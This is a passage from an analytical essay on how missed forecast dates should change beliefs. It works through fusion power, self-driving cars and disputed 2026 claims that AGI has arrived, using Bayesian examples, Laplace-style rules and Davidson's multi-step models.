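The three middle paths cost almost the same in total, although their dates are 12 years apart. In effect, ERDA assumed that a plant needed about $15 billion of work and would be ready once someone had paid for that work. The agency also warned that the dates depended on how well the physics and engineering went.

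Stephen Dean, who chaired the group that wrote the plan, describes in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) how funding fell short. In 1980 Congress passed an Act calling for a 20-year, $20 billion effort, but the government never carried it out. By 1990 the yearly budget was $318 million, or roughly $160 million in 1978 dollars. The aggressive path had called for $746 million that year, and the moderate one for $613 million. By 1997 the budget had fallen to roughly $90 million in 1978 dollars. That left the program close to the lowest path, on which ERDA thought a plant might never be built.

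The lack of a plant by 1998 was therefore weak evidence about the engineers' judgement. Suppose a reader in 1976 gave the aggressive path a 60% chance of producing a plant by 1998 if the engineers were right, and a 20% chance if they were too hopeful. If Congress had paid for that path, a miss would have had a 40% chance in the first case and an 80% chance in the second, so it would have halved the odds that the engineers were right. Without the money, a miss was nearly certain in both cases, so the odds should hardly have moved.

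Around 1990 an official panel proposed 2025 as the next target date for a demonstration fusion plant and wanted the budget to reach $620 million by 1996. Congress instead cut the budget to $244 million that year, and the government's advisers then drew up a programme with no target date.

### Delays that money doesn't explain

Lack of money can't explain every missed date. ITER, an experimental reactor under construction in France, has had the backing of most of the world's large economies since 2006, when its members expected it to start in 2016. In 2010 they moved the start to 2019, in 2016 to 2025, and in 2024 to 2034. Each date was nine or ten years away when they announced it. The 2034 date is for a more complete machine than the earlier dates were, so part of the last delay is due to a change of plan.

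A forecaster waiting for a purely random event would expect the same further wait every time she looked, but in construction each finished part should bring the end closer. ITER's repeated delays show that its planners kept underestimating the remaining work, so readers should allow for the 2034 date to slip too.

The National Ignition Facility in California fires lasers at a pellet of fuel. In 2004, Dean reported that it was aiming for ignition around 2010. Its scientists succeeded in December 2022, when the fuel released about 3.15 megajoules of energy after the lasers had delivered 2.05. Ignition came 18 years after Dean's report instead of about six, even though defence money had made the programme far better funded than the rest of fusion research.

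That result ruled out one sense in which fusion power might have been impossible, because it showed that a laboratory can get more energy out of fusion fuel than it puts in. A power plant is still a long way off, because the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver those two. No other machine had passed the same threshold by August 2026, according to *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), a post for the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems.

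### Always 30 years away

According to an old joke, fusion is 30 years away and always will be. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) draws on 60 years in the field to give a more exact version, in which the reactor was expected in 10 years when the research programmes were 10 years old, and in 20 years when they were 20 years old.

Both versions of the joke are coherent forecasts. Turchi's matches Gott's rule, which gives a 50% chance that the event will happen within a further period as long as the wait so far. The original fits someone who believes the chance of success stays at about 2.3% each year. Neither forecast suits an engineer with a schedule, who claims to know much more than how long people have been trying.

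*How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) fitted curves to 45 published remarks, made from 1986 to 2022, on how far off fusion was. The first two columns below give the paper's summary, and their sum is the date that each generation of remarks implied.

| Year | Fusion said to be this far away | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 years | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 years | 2031 |
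| 2013 | 27.8 years | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 years | 2041 |

The implied date for fusion power slipped by 19 years in the first decade and by about ten in the second, then stopped moving. Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke that fusion is always decades away is wrong, and that progress towards fusion is accelerating.

The data are too weak to support that conclusion. At least ten of the 45 remarks are versions of the joke, including one from a 2011 book written to dispel it. Another entry comes from Dean's history, which mentions the 1990 panel's target of 2025. The dataset records this as a 2005 forecast that fusion was 20 years away, although the funding for that target had disappeared long before. Even a clean set of remarks would show only that people had become more hopeful, and no one can tell whether that hope was justified until the predicted dates arrive.

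### The private firms' dates

Several of those dates are close. Helion Energy, a company near Seattle, until recently aimed to have its first power station producing electricity by 2028. In September 2026, *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that the company was quietly hedging. By November its target was full power by the end of 2030, according to Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants from the Next* (2026).

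Commonwealth Fusion Systems once planned to start SPARC, its demonstration machine, in 2025. In August 2026 the company expected to start it "in coming months". The company's head told G20 representatives that fusion could begin supplying the US grid in the early 2030s (IANS's *Fusion power could reach US grid by 2030s* (2026)). SPARC won't supply electricity, so a successful start wouldn't test the early-2030s forecast.

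About 70% of fusion firms still expect commercial electricity by the 2030s (Banks, 2026, *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*). The figure was about 75% in 2022, so the industry's expectations have barely changed in four years.

One firm's delay should change the forecast for that firm more than the forecast for fusion as a whole, because the first plant will come from whichever firm succeeds first. If ten firms each had an independent 5% chance of a working plant by 2035, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 40%. With the same 5% chance each, the real figure is lower because several firms use similar machines, and a problem with the materials or the fuel supply could stop most of them at once.

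### Counting years and counting money

The 1976 plan suggests counting money spent instead of years elapsed, much as Davidson counts researchers or computing power for AGI. By 1990 the US had worked on fusion for about 39 years and spent about $11 billion, in 1990 dollars. A forecaster in 1990 could put either figure into the version of Laplace's rule that doesn't depend on the unit to estimate the chance of a demonstration plant within ten years.

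| What the forecaster counts | Assumption about the next ten years | Chance of a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | None needed | 10/49 = 20% |
| Money | $600 million a year, about what the panel wanted | 6/17 = 35% |
| Money | $200 million a year, closer to what Congress provided | 2/13 = 15% |

A forecast that counts money falls when Congress cuts the fusion budget, while one that counts years does not change. None of these figures is a good forecast by itself, because the rule does not account for how hard fusion is. But comparing them shows how much the evidence from a year without fusion power can vary.

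The choice between counting money and counting years matters even more now. According to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026), 56 surveyed companies raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, nearly a third of the $14.24 billion raised over six years. If they kept raising money at that rate and spent it all, that would add about $45 billion over another ten years. The rule gives a 76% chance of a plant in that time if it counts only private money, but 12% if it counts the 75 or so calendar years since research began.

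The 76% is far too high because it doesn't count decades of public research that also failed to produce a plant. It also leaves out any starting estimate of the cost. ERDA's $15 billion is about $75 billion in today's money. A forecaster who would have given even odds of success for that sum should add it to the spending on record, as the corrected rule adds w years. This lowers her 76% to about 33%. Counting public spending as well would lower it further.

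Money is also an imperfect unit. Ten firms building similar machines may learn little more than one would, and money raised this year may not produce results until the 2030s. The 12% figure errs in the opposite direction, because it gives 1997, when Congress was dismantling the programme, the same weight as 2026.

### Dated promises about cars

Companies developing self-driving cars made their promises over much shorter periods, and nearly all of those dates have now passed.

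| Who and when | What they promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012 | Ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Its successor Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | Large numbers of ride-hailing cars with no steering wheel in 2021 | Argo AI, the company Ford had backed to develop the system, closed in 2022 |
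| Tesla, 2016 | A car would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
| General Motors, 2017 | A robotaxi service in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022; General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024 |
| Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Paid rides began in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

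The companies spent billions of dollars, so a lack of money doesn't explain these misses. Some forecasts were further off than others. Google expected the public to wait five years, and the wait was eight. General Motors also started its service about three years late, but California suspended its permits after one of its Cruise cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. A forecaster could have been nearly right about the date of the first ride and still wrong about whether the business would last.

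### A ride in some cities and a car that drives anywhere

People who said "self-driving cars by 2020" could have meant that a member of the public would be able to pay for a ride, in at least one city, in a car with nobody at the wheel. That happened in 2020. They could also have meant a car that can drive itself anywhere a competent person could, which engineers call Level 5 and nobody has yet built. A forecaster who mixes up the two can claim to have been right or wrong as she pleases. Forecasts of AI milestones have the same problem.

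The first event has led to a sizeable business. Waymo served 15 US metropolitan areas in October 2026, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). In September, it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year earlier, according to state filings analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

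The same filings show that Waymo's remote staff still helped its Californian cars 161,824 times between July and September, or about four times per 100 rides. The company had also stopped using freeways for more than two months, and resumed only at the end of July. Nearly half the miles its cars drove in California that quarter were without a passenger, though this is more a problem for the business than for the technology.

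Service also grows one area at a time. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). At that pace, covering the land area of the United States would take about 270 years, although most of the population lives in a far smaller area. In California, Waymo also needs the state's permission to expand.

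*Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report that Waymo wants to expand from roughly 4,000 cars to 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling its fleet in ten weeks. Missing that target would give some evidence about factories and permits, but very little about whether a car will ever be able to drive itself everywhere.

The first paid driverless ride should raise the probability of a car that can drive anywhere, but by a limited amount. A car that can drive anywhere can also drive in Phoenix, so the second event can't happen without the first. Suppose that in 2015 a forecaster gave a 50% chance of a paid driverless ride by the end of 2020, and a 20% chance of a car that can drive anywhere by 2035. Learning that the ride had happened on time could raise the 20% to at most 40%, and only if she had ruled out getting such a car by 2035 without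 a paid ride by the end of 2020.

### A forecast that is too narrow

Suppose that at the start of 2013 a forecaster is sure of when a car that can drive anywhere will arrive. Her forecast is a bell curve centred on the start of 2020, with a standard deviation of two years, so she gives the car a 93% chance of arriving before 2023.

The self-driving car doesn't arrive. She rescales the remaining probability and finds even odds that it will arrive within about eight months. If it still hasn't arrived at the start of 2026, the same calculation gives five months. The tail of a bell curve falls so steeply that nearly all the remaining probability always lies in the near future. Each miss therefore shortens the wait she expects, even though her arithmetic is correct.

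Suppose instead that she had put 80% of her weight on the bell curve, which gave a 6.7% chance of no arrival before 2023, and 20% on a much broader forecast, which gave an 80% chance. Multiplying each weight by the matching chance gives 0.8 × 0.067 = 0.054 for the bell curve and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the broad forecast. The broad forecast now has 0.16/0.214, or about 75%, of the weight.

The table's broad forecast is the corrected version of Laplace's rule, starting in 2013 with even odds of arrival within 40 years. The last column combines the two forecasts and shows how much longer the wait must be for the odds of arrival to be even.

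| Start of | Chance the bell curve gave to no arrival by then | Further wait, bell curve alone | Weight on the broad forecast | Further wait, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 50% | 16 months | 30% | 2 years |
| 2022 | 16% | 10 months | 56% | 6 years |
| 2023 | 7% | 8 months | 75% | 25 years |
| 2026 | 0.1% | 5 months | 99% | 52 years |

The combined forecast jumps from "about two years" to "about 25" between 2020 and 2023. She has followed Bayes' rule throughout, though the jump might look like panic to someone who saw only her announcements. The forecast changed so suddenly because she had been so confident in the bell curve. If she had given the broad forecast half the weight in 2013, her even-odds date would have been later from the start and would have moved less.

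The missed dates mainly show that the bell curve was wrong. They provide little evidence about whether 40 years was the right figure to use in the broad forecast, and the exact length of the new wait depends on that forecast.

In 2016, 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2022, Elon Musk forecast that Tesla would have full self-driving, or something close to it, within roughly a year. These forecasts looked like the bell curve without the broad alternative. Whatever he privately believed, his listeners could have given that alternative a 20% weight themselves.

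### When a miss discredits the method

A forecaster who gives events a 70% chance of happening by 2030 should miss three times in ten, so one miss does not discredit her method. A miss is evidence against her method when she had called it very unlikely. Suppose a listener is 90% sure that a forecaster's method is good, meaning that events she calls 90% likely happen 90% of the time. If the method is bad, they happen only 20% of the time. After one miss, the listener should be 53% sure that the method is good, after two 12%, and after three less than 2%.

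Three misses count separately even if a single hidden obstacle caused them all, because each new forecast should have taken the earlier misses into account, including the chance that whatever caused them would persist. If a forecaster said "90% within a year" three times running, her forecasts implied that the chance of three misses was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

A forecaster's response to a missed date is therefore as informative as the miss. Listeners have a reason to treat her next date as a new forecast if she widens her range, or explains which assumption failed and changes it, but not if she moves the date by a year and keeps everything else. The 1976 fusion plan does well by this standard because it stated its main condition in advance, and that condition failed.

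Many forecasters never give the numbers a listener needs to update a forecast after a missed date. *Oh Dear! Only 20 Years Left* (2024) describes a collection of 79 predictions of climate apocalypse, of which 48 had expired by the end of 2020. About 43% of the 79 made no mention of uncertainty. The collection can't be used to estimate how often such predictions fail, because few people would survive to compile one if a prediction came true. But a prediction with no stated uncertainty, taken literally, is a claim of certainty, and a single miss refutes it. On a more charitable reading, the forecaster was unsure but didn't say how unsure, so the listener has to guess and can learn less from a miss.

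A company's launch date may be a target rather than a forecast. Executives set ambitious dates to attract investors and hurry staff, and may privately expect to miss them. In that case, the mistake is made by people who treat the target as a forecast. Forecasters can adjust a new target by checking how late the same organization's earlier ones were. This is possible for Tesla and ITER, but not for a firm that has yet to reach its first deadline.

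### Late and never

The failure of a forecasting method doesn't show that the events it predicted will never happen. If Musk's dates contain no information, a listener should ignore them and return to whatever she would have believed without them, rather than conclude that cars will never drive themselves. Anyone who concluded that in 2018 or 2019, after the first promises had failed, would have been proved wrong within two years by paid driverless rides. The National Ignition Facility also achieved ignition, though 12 years late.

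Lists of technologies that are "always 20 years away" exaggerate the chance that a delayed technology will never work, because people drop a technology from the list once it works. Lists of famous open problems have the same bias.

Seventy-five years without a fusion plant is some evidence that there will never be one, but not strong evidence. Suppose that in 1951 a forecaster gave a 10% chance that fusion power would never arrive. She spread the other 90% over possible arrival dates using the corrected version of Laplace's rule, with even odds of arrival within 50 years if it arrived at all. If fusion power was going to arrive eventually, the chance of it taking more than 75 years was 50/125, or 40%. Her probability for "never" should therefore have risen from 10% to about 22%. She would still think a plant will likely run one day, but would give only about a 6% chance that one starts in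 the next ten years. The 6% doesn't account for today's budgets, SPARC or the 2022 ignition, which are all reasons to raise it.

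## When people disagree whether the event has happened

All the rules so far assume that we can simply observe that the event hasn't happened yet. That was nearly true for the Riemann hypothesis, because a computer could check the proof, but it isn't true for AGI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, as Fried reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Forecasters therefore have to decide whether AGI had arrived by the end of 2026 before they can count that year as another one without it.

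### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. In her 2004 book *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck described it as a recurring pattern. The computer scientist Larry Tesler had made the same point around 1970. He is usually quoted as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet, but he writes in his *CV* that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He explains that many people define humanity partly by an intelligence they believe is unique, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do must be something else. People who reason this way will never agree that machine intelligence has arrived.

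*Quote*, Garson's post on the history of such sayings, lists versions from 1983 onwards, which describe different habits. According to one from 1984, if it's useful, it isn't AI. This only changes the label. According to one from 1985, if you understand how it works, it isn't AI. In this case people may have learned something, because seeing how a program does a task can show that the task needed less intelligence than they thought.

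In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), for example, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could do nothing but play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching enormous numbers of positions. People who then dropped chess as a test of general intelligence had learned that a program could win without it.

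People may also change a criterion to avoid conceding, and outsiders cannot easily tell this from an honest correction. They can judge better if they know whether the critic doubted the test before a machine passed it, and whether ordinary people would pass the replacement. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a text conversation, had plenty of early critics. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled a third of its judges by posing as a 13-year-old boy, which suggested that short conversations with non-experts were too easy. The test had lost much of its standing by March 2025, when researchers at the University of California San Diego tested GPT-4.5. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the real people, as Johnson reports for the university.

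ARC Prize's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, all of which people can solve. Before the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the benchmark's developers said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that AGI couldn't have arrived while the benchmark was unsolved, but that solving it wouldn't prove that AGI had arrived. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% when it could keep its hidden reasoning between steps. In the easier set-up, it also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI and says it was wrong, but it still doesn't call Astra AGI.

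That position is consistent, but the result is still evidence and should change a forecast, even if the test was never meant as proof. If a forecaster thought that AGI would certainly solve the benchmark and that a system short of AGI had a 50% chance of solving it, Astra's success should double her odds that Astra is AGI.

### Claims that AGI has already arrived

Some people think AGI arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to when machines "started to have language". Musser explains that a system's generality is separate from its capability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language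 models were general but barely articulate. The writer Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, declared in January 2026 that AGI was here and that nobody would ever know exactly when it came.

In early 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues in San Diego published a more detailed argument in *Nature* that if individual people have general intelligence, current language models do too. As Johnson describes it, they set out three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert work, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. They judged that models had reached the lower two levels and thought it unfair to demand the highest from a machine. They also rejected the idea that general intelligence requires a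 body, pointing out that Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not diminish his intelligence.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, which high scores on known tests don't establish. They cite a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The models' ratings often matched people's, but the models were confident where people withheld judgment for lack of evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that the *Nature* argument depends on functionalism, the theory that minds should be judged by what they do, so someone who rejects that theory won't accept any amount of good performance as proof.

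In the first reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down AI's mathematical results partly because some of the problems were obscure, and said that models struggle with long chains of reasoning. Neither point fits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis later that year. Their doubts about reliability have better support. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article on why people won't call GPT-6 AGI, says that Astra can complete 12-hour tasks alone with a 50% success rate, but only 70-minute tasks with an 80% success rate. It also describes a San Francisco shop run by an AI system, which fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months.

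Much of this dispute is about what counts as the event. Chen and colleagues require the breadth and competence of an individual person, while Davidson requires the ability to do virtually any cognitive task at no more than a human's cost. Astra's 99.9% run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $18,817, enough to pay people for about 1,470 attempts at a game, so it could fail Davidson's definition on cost alone. Chen and colleagues could therefore be right that the event they define has happened, even if the one Davidson forecast has not.

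Huxiu also argues that the disagreement itself shows that AGI hasn't arrived, since a real arrival would end it. That follows only if people would reliably recognise AGI. Given the AI effect and the number of competing definitions, people would probably still be arguing in September 2026 even if AGI had arrived, so their disagreement is weak evidence either way.

### Definitions that make the target easier

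AI researchers and companies, as well as critics of AI, have moved the criterion. Musser observes that researchers used to redraw the boundary between machines and people after each advance to keep the two apart, whereas the leading companies now try to erase it. The companies have commercial reasons to do so.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Franzen (2026) compares the launch of Astra with this standard in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think such economic definitions weaken the term, but this one is hard to meet. A system could meet Chen and colleagues' standard long before it outperformed people at most paid work. The press reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed to count AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit.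 That target doesn't directly measure generality, since a popular but narrow product could reach it and a general system sold cheaply might not.

The contract also gave the two companies opposite interests in whether AGI was declared. Under the October 2025 terms, which Willison quotes, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until 2030 or until an expert panel verified AGI, whichever came first, so OpenAI would gain from an early declaration. In April 2026 the companies replaced those terms with fixed dates. By September Brockman described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" with no contractual effect. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) takes this remark as a sign that AGI has become a marketing term.

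In March 2026 and again in September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. In between, he told investors that the milestone was senseless, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Nvidia makes the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

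A forecaster can still learn a little from such announcements. Suppose she gives a 20% chance that a system meeting her own definition exists. She thinks a company would announce AGI with 90% probability if it had built one, and with 60% probability if it had only built something impressive. An announcement should then raise her probability from 20% to about 27%.

### What "no acknowledged arrival" is worth

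The opposite error, in which the event happens and people don't acknowledge it, weakens the evidence from a long wait. Let r be the probability that people acknowledge the event if it happens, and let S be the probability, under a given hypothesis, that it hasn't happened by now. There are two ways to reach today with no acknowledged arrival. Either the event hasn't happened, which has probability S, or it has happened and nobody gave it credit, which has probability (1 − r)(1 − S). The likelihood of the observation is therefore

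S + (1 − r)(1 − S).

If r is 1, this equals S, as in the earlier sections. If r is 0, it equals 1 under every hypothesis, so the wait is not evidence for or against any of them.

The earlier example started with 40% on easy (a 5% chance each year), 40% on hard (0.5%) and 20% on impossible. After 30 years, S is 0.215 if the event is easy, so if r is 0.5, the likelihood is 0.215 + 0.5 × 0.785, or 0.607. The likelihood is 0.930 for hard and 1 for impossible. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 0.243, 0.372 and 0.200, and dividing each by their total gives about 30% for easy, 46% for hard and 25% for impossible.

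| Chance that people acknowledge an arrival | Years without an acknowledged arrival | Easy | Hard | Impossible | Chance that it has already happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 14% | 55% | 32% | 0% |
| 90% | 30 | 18% | 52% | 30% | 6% |
| 50% | 30 | 30% | 46% | 25% | 23% |
| 100% | 150 | under 0.1% | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| 90% | 150 | 9% | 47% | 44% | 14% |
| 50% | 150 | 29% | 42% | 29% | 44% |

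Imperfect acknowledgement limits how much a wait can prove. The likelihood never falls below 1 − r, the chance that an arrival goes unacknowledged. With r at 0.5, even an endless wait can only halve the odds of easy against impossible, and the three probabilities in this example settle at a third each. A small chance of a missed arrival matters more as the wait grows. With r at 0.9, the easy hypothesis keeps a probability of 9% after 150 years, compared with almost nothing if acknowledgement were certain.

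The last column overlaps with the columns for easy and hard. With r at 0.5, after 30 years the forecaster gives a 23% chance that the event has already happened. If it hasn't, her forecast is the same as it would be with perfect acknowledgement, about a 1% chance in the next year. She should report these two parts separately, because a single date would hide the possibility that the event has already happened.

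Choosing r requires a judgement about people, and the AI effect suggests only that r is well below 1 for AGI. A forecaster who can't decide whether critics are refusing to concede or have found real faults in the old tests can average the values of r that the two views imply. For example, if she thinks it equally likely that people would always recognise an arrival or never would, she can use r = 0.5, provided her doubt about people is unrelated to how hard the event is to achieve.

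Waiting without an acknowledged arrival is stronger evidence if people recognise the event late than if they never recognise it. If they always recognise it ten years after it happens, 30 years without an acknowledged arrival show only that it didn't happen in the first 20, and the probabilities are about 20%, 51% and 28%. A longer wait eventually makes up for the delay.

### Fixing the criteria, the milestones or the judges

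The usual remedy is to write down resolution criteria, the conditions under which a forecast counts as having come true, before anyone makes the forecast. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on a forecasting website, asks for a single system that meets four conditions:

- It passes a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
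- It scores at the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data.
- It learns the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explores all 24 rooms.
- It gets at least 90% on a set of questions about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.

These conditions prevent anyone from redefining the event later, but they also reflect what the question's writers thought in 2020 would be difficult. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four, because it is the only one with an opponent trying to make the machine fail. The last Loebner contest took place in 2019. In Manifold's market on the same question, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge*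 and the requirement for a single system. The question may therefore stay unresolved even when a capable model exists, because nobody has run the old tests on it, which is another way for r to fall below 1.

Requiring every condition to be met also makes the date later. If four independent conditions each have an 80% chance of being met by some year, the chance that all four are met by then is 41%. The community's median date on the Metaculus question was October 2026 with 1,581 forecasters, and later May 2027 with 1,663. Those dates partly reflect when forecasters expected the slowest test to be passed.

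Metaculus also has a stricter question. To satisfy it, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test with images and audio (Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*) and be able to assemble a complicated model car. In March 2026 the estimate was September 2032, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. Chen and colleagues would call the car irrelevant to intelligence. Others think the question is still too easy. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, only seven traders took part, and they gave a 76% chance that the first system to satisfy it wouldn't deserve the name AGI. The two Metaculus dates are about five years apart largely because the questions set different conditions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that the wording of forecasting sites' criteria constantly catches people out.

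Tracking several milestones separately avoids relying on a single definition. For driverless cars, for example, a paid driverless ride and a car that can drive anywhere are separate milestones. AGI Society compared Astra with tests ranging from Turing's to a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The comparison also shows why it matters which system achieved each result. A more capable internal model produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra only formalised and checked it.

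Separate milestones give forecasters earlier feedback, but they don't produce a date for AGI unless someone decides how many are enough. Without such a rule, people who agree on which milestones machines have passed can still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

Named judges can handle cases that no written test foresaw. They also bring their own views, and the parties who appoint them can remove them, as OpenAI and Microsoft did when they dropped the verification panel about six months after announcing it. A trader in the Manifold market objected to relying on industry experts, calling them biased. More judges help if their errors are independent. If each of three judges has a 70% chance of recognising a real arrival and a 10% chance of endorsing a false one, a majority vote raises the first chance to 78% and lowers the second to 3%. Judges who share a theory of mind tend to make the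 same mistakes, so a vote among them adds little. Choosing judges who disagree about functionalism would make their errors more independent, but they might then never agree that AGI has arrived.

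## What a missed date says when progress can be observed

People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived can still measure how fast AI systems are improving, and such a measurement can change a forecast far more than another year without AGI. By Bayes' rule, an observation that a forecaster gave probability p beforehand can multiply the probability of any hypothesis by at most 1/p. If she thought a year without AGI was 95% likely, observing one can raise the probability of a hypothesis from 20% to about 21% at most. An observation to which she gave only a 4% chance could raise a hypothesis's probability up to 25-fold.

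The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, show the difference. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his even-odds date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August he gave even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. By November he and his colleagues thought it would probably arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The dates moved closer even though nothing they were forecasting had arrived. The November change came mainly from new evidence that AI was speeding up progress at one company by a factor of about 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by then had less than a 4% chance.

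### Several steps instead of one

Under Davidson's basic rule, AGI is more likely to arrive in the first year than in any later one. The complaint about this is strongest if AGI needs several separate advances. If it needs four, and each has an independent 10% chance of coming in the first year, the chance of getting all four that year is 1 in 10,000.

Davidson tests how much this matters with two further models. In his conjunctive model, AGI requires several independent achievements, such as automating teaching and automating driving, which can come in any order. He gives each one the same kind of prior he uses for AGI as a whole, then multiplies the probabilities that each has been achieved by a given date to get the probability of AGI by then. In his sequential model, the steps must happen in order, with at most one completed in each trial.

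In both models the hazard starts near zero and climbs for decades. In the conjunctive model it then slowly falls, because a long wait suggests that whatever remains is hard. Davidson finds the early rise more intuitive than the basic rule, since AGI surely had a better chance of arriving in 1970 than in 1957.

However, the forecasts for 2036 hardly change. The table gives the chance of AGI by then, as seen from the end of 2020. Davidson adjusts the difficulty of each achievement so that every model in a row gives the same chance of AGI in the first 100 years.

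| First-trial probability in the basic rule | One achievement | Two achievements | 100 achievements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 14% | 15% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

After 35 years, the yearly chances in the conjunctive and basic models differ by less than a factor of two. The sequential model takes about 50 years to come that close. The multi-step forecasts end up slightly higher because the 100-year total is fixed, so any probability taken from the early decades has to go to later ones.

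The models also agree because Davidson's isolated forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain. For all she knows, researchers have finished every step but one. If she knew that several were left, her forecast could fall below the basic rule's. It could also do so if she set a low enough chance of AGI over 500 years, instead of setting the chance over 100. Davidson thinks it unreasonable to be confident that AGI is that hard, but reasonable to give that possibility some weight.

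### Seeing the steps completed

Suppose a technology needs three steps in order, and each takes ten years on average, with a constant chance of completion. After thirty years, the isolated forecaster can see only that the technology doesn't exist yet.

| What the forecaster knows after 30 years | Chance of arrival in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| Only that the technology hasn't arrived | 44% |
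| No step is complete | 8% |
| One step is complete | 26% |
| Two steps are complete | 63% |

If another ten years pass without the technology, the forecaster in the first row raises her estimate from 44% to 48%, because it is more likely that only one step remains. A forecaster who had seen one step completed learns much more from the same decade. Her estimate stays at 26% if the second step is still unfinished and rises to 63% if it is done.

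In this example she knows how long the steps take. If she didn't, the completed steps would also help her estimate that, because they count as real successes in the version of Laplace's rule that doesn't depend on the time unit. Suppose all three steps are equally hard and researchers finished two in 30 years. With two real successes, the number of virtual successes makes little difference, since the chance that the third step follows within ten years is 58% with one and 51% with half of one.

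That inference works only if the steps resemble each other. Davidson assumes they don't, so in his models two easy steps are no evidence that the third will be easy. If people had worked on the third step for all 30 years without success, the same rule would give only 25% or 13%. He calls complete independence fairly unrealistic, but notes that the steps need to be only roughly independent, and that this needs to be true for only two of the parts of AGI.

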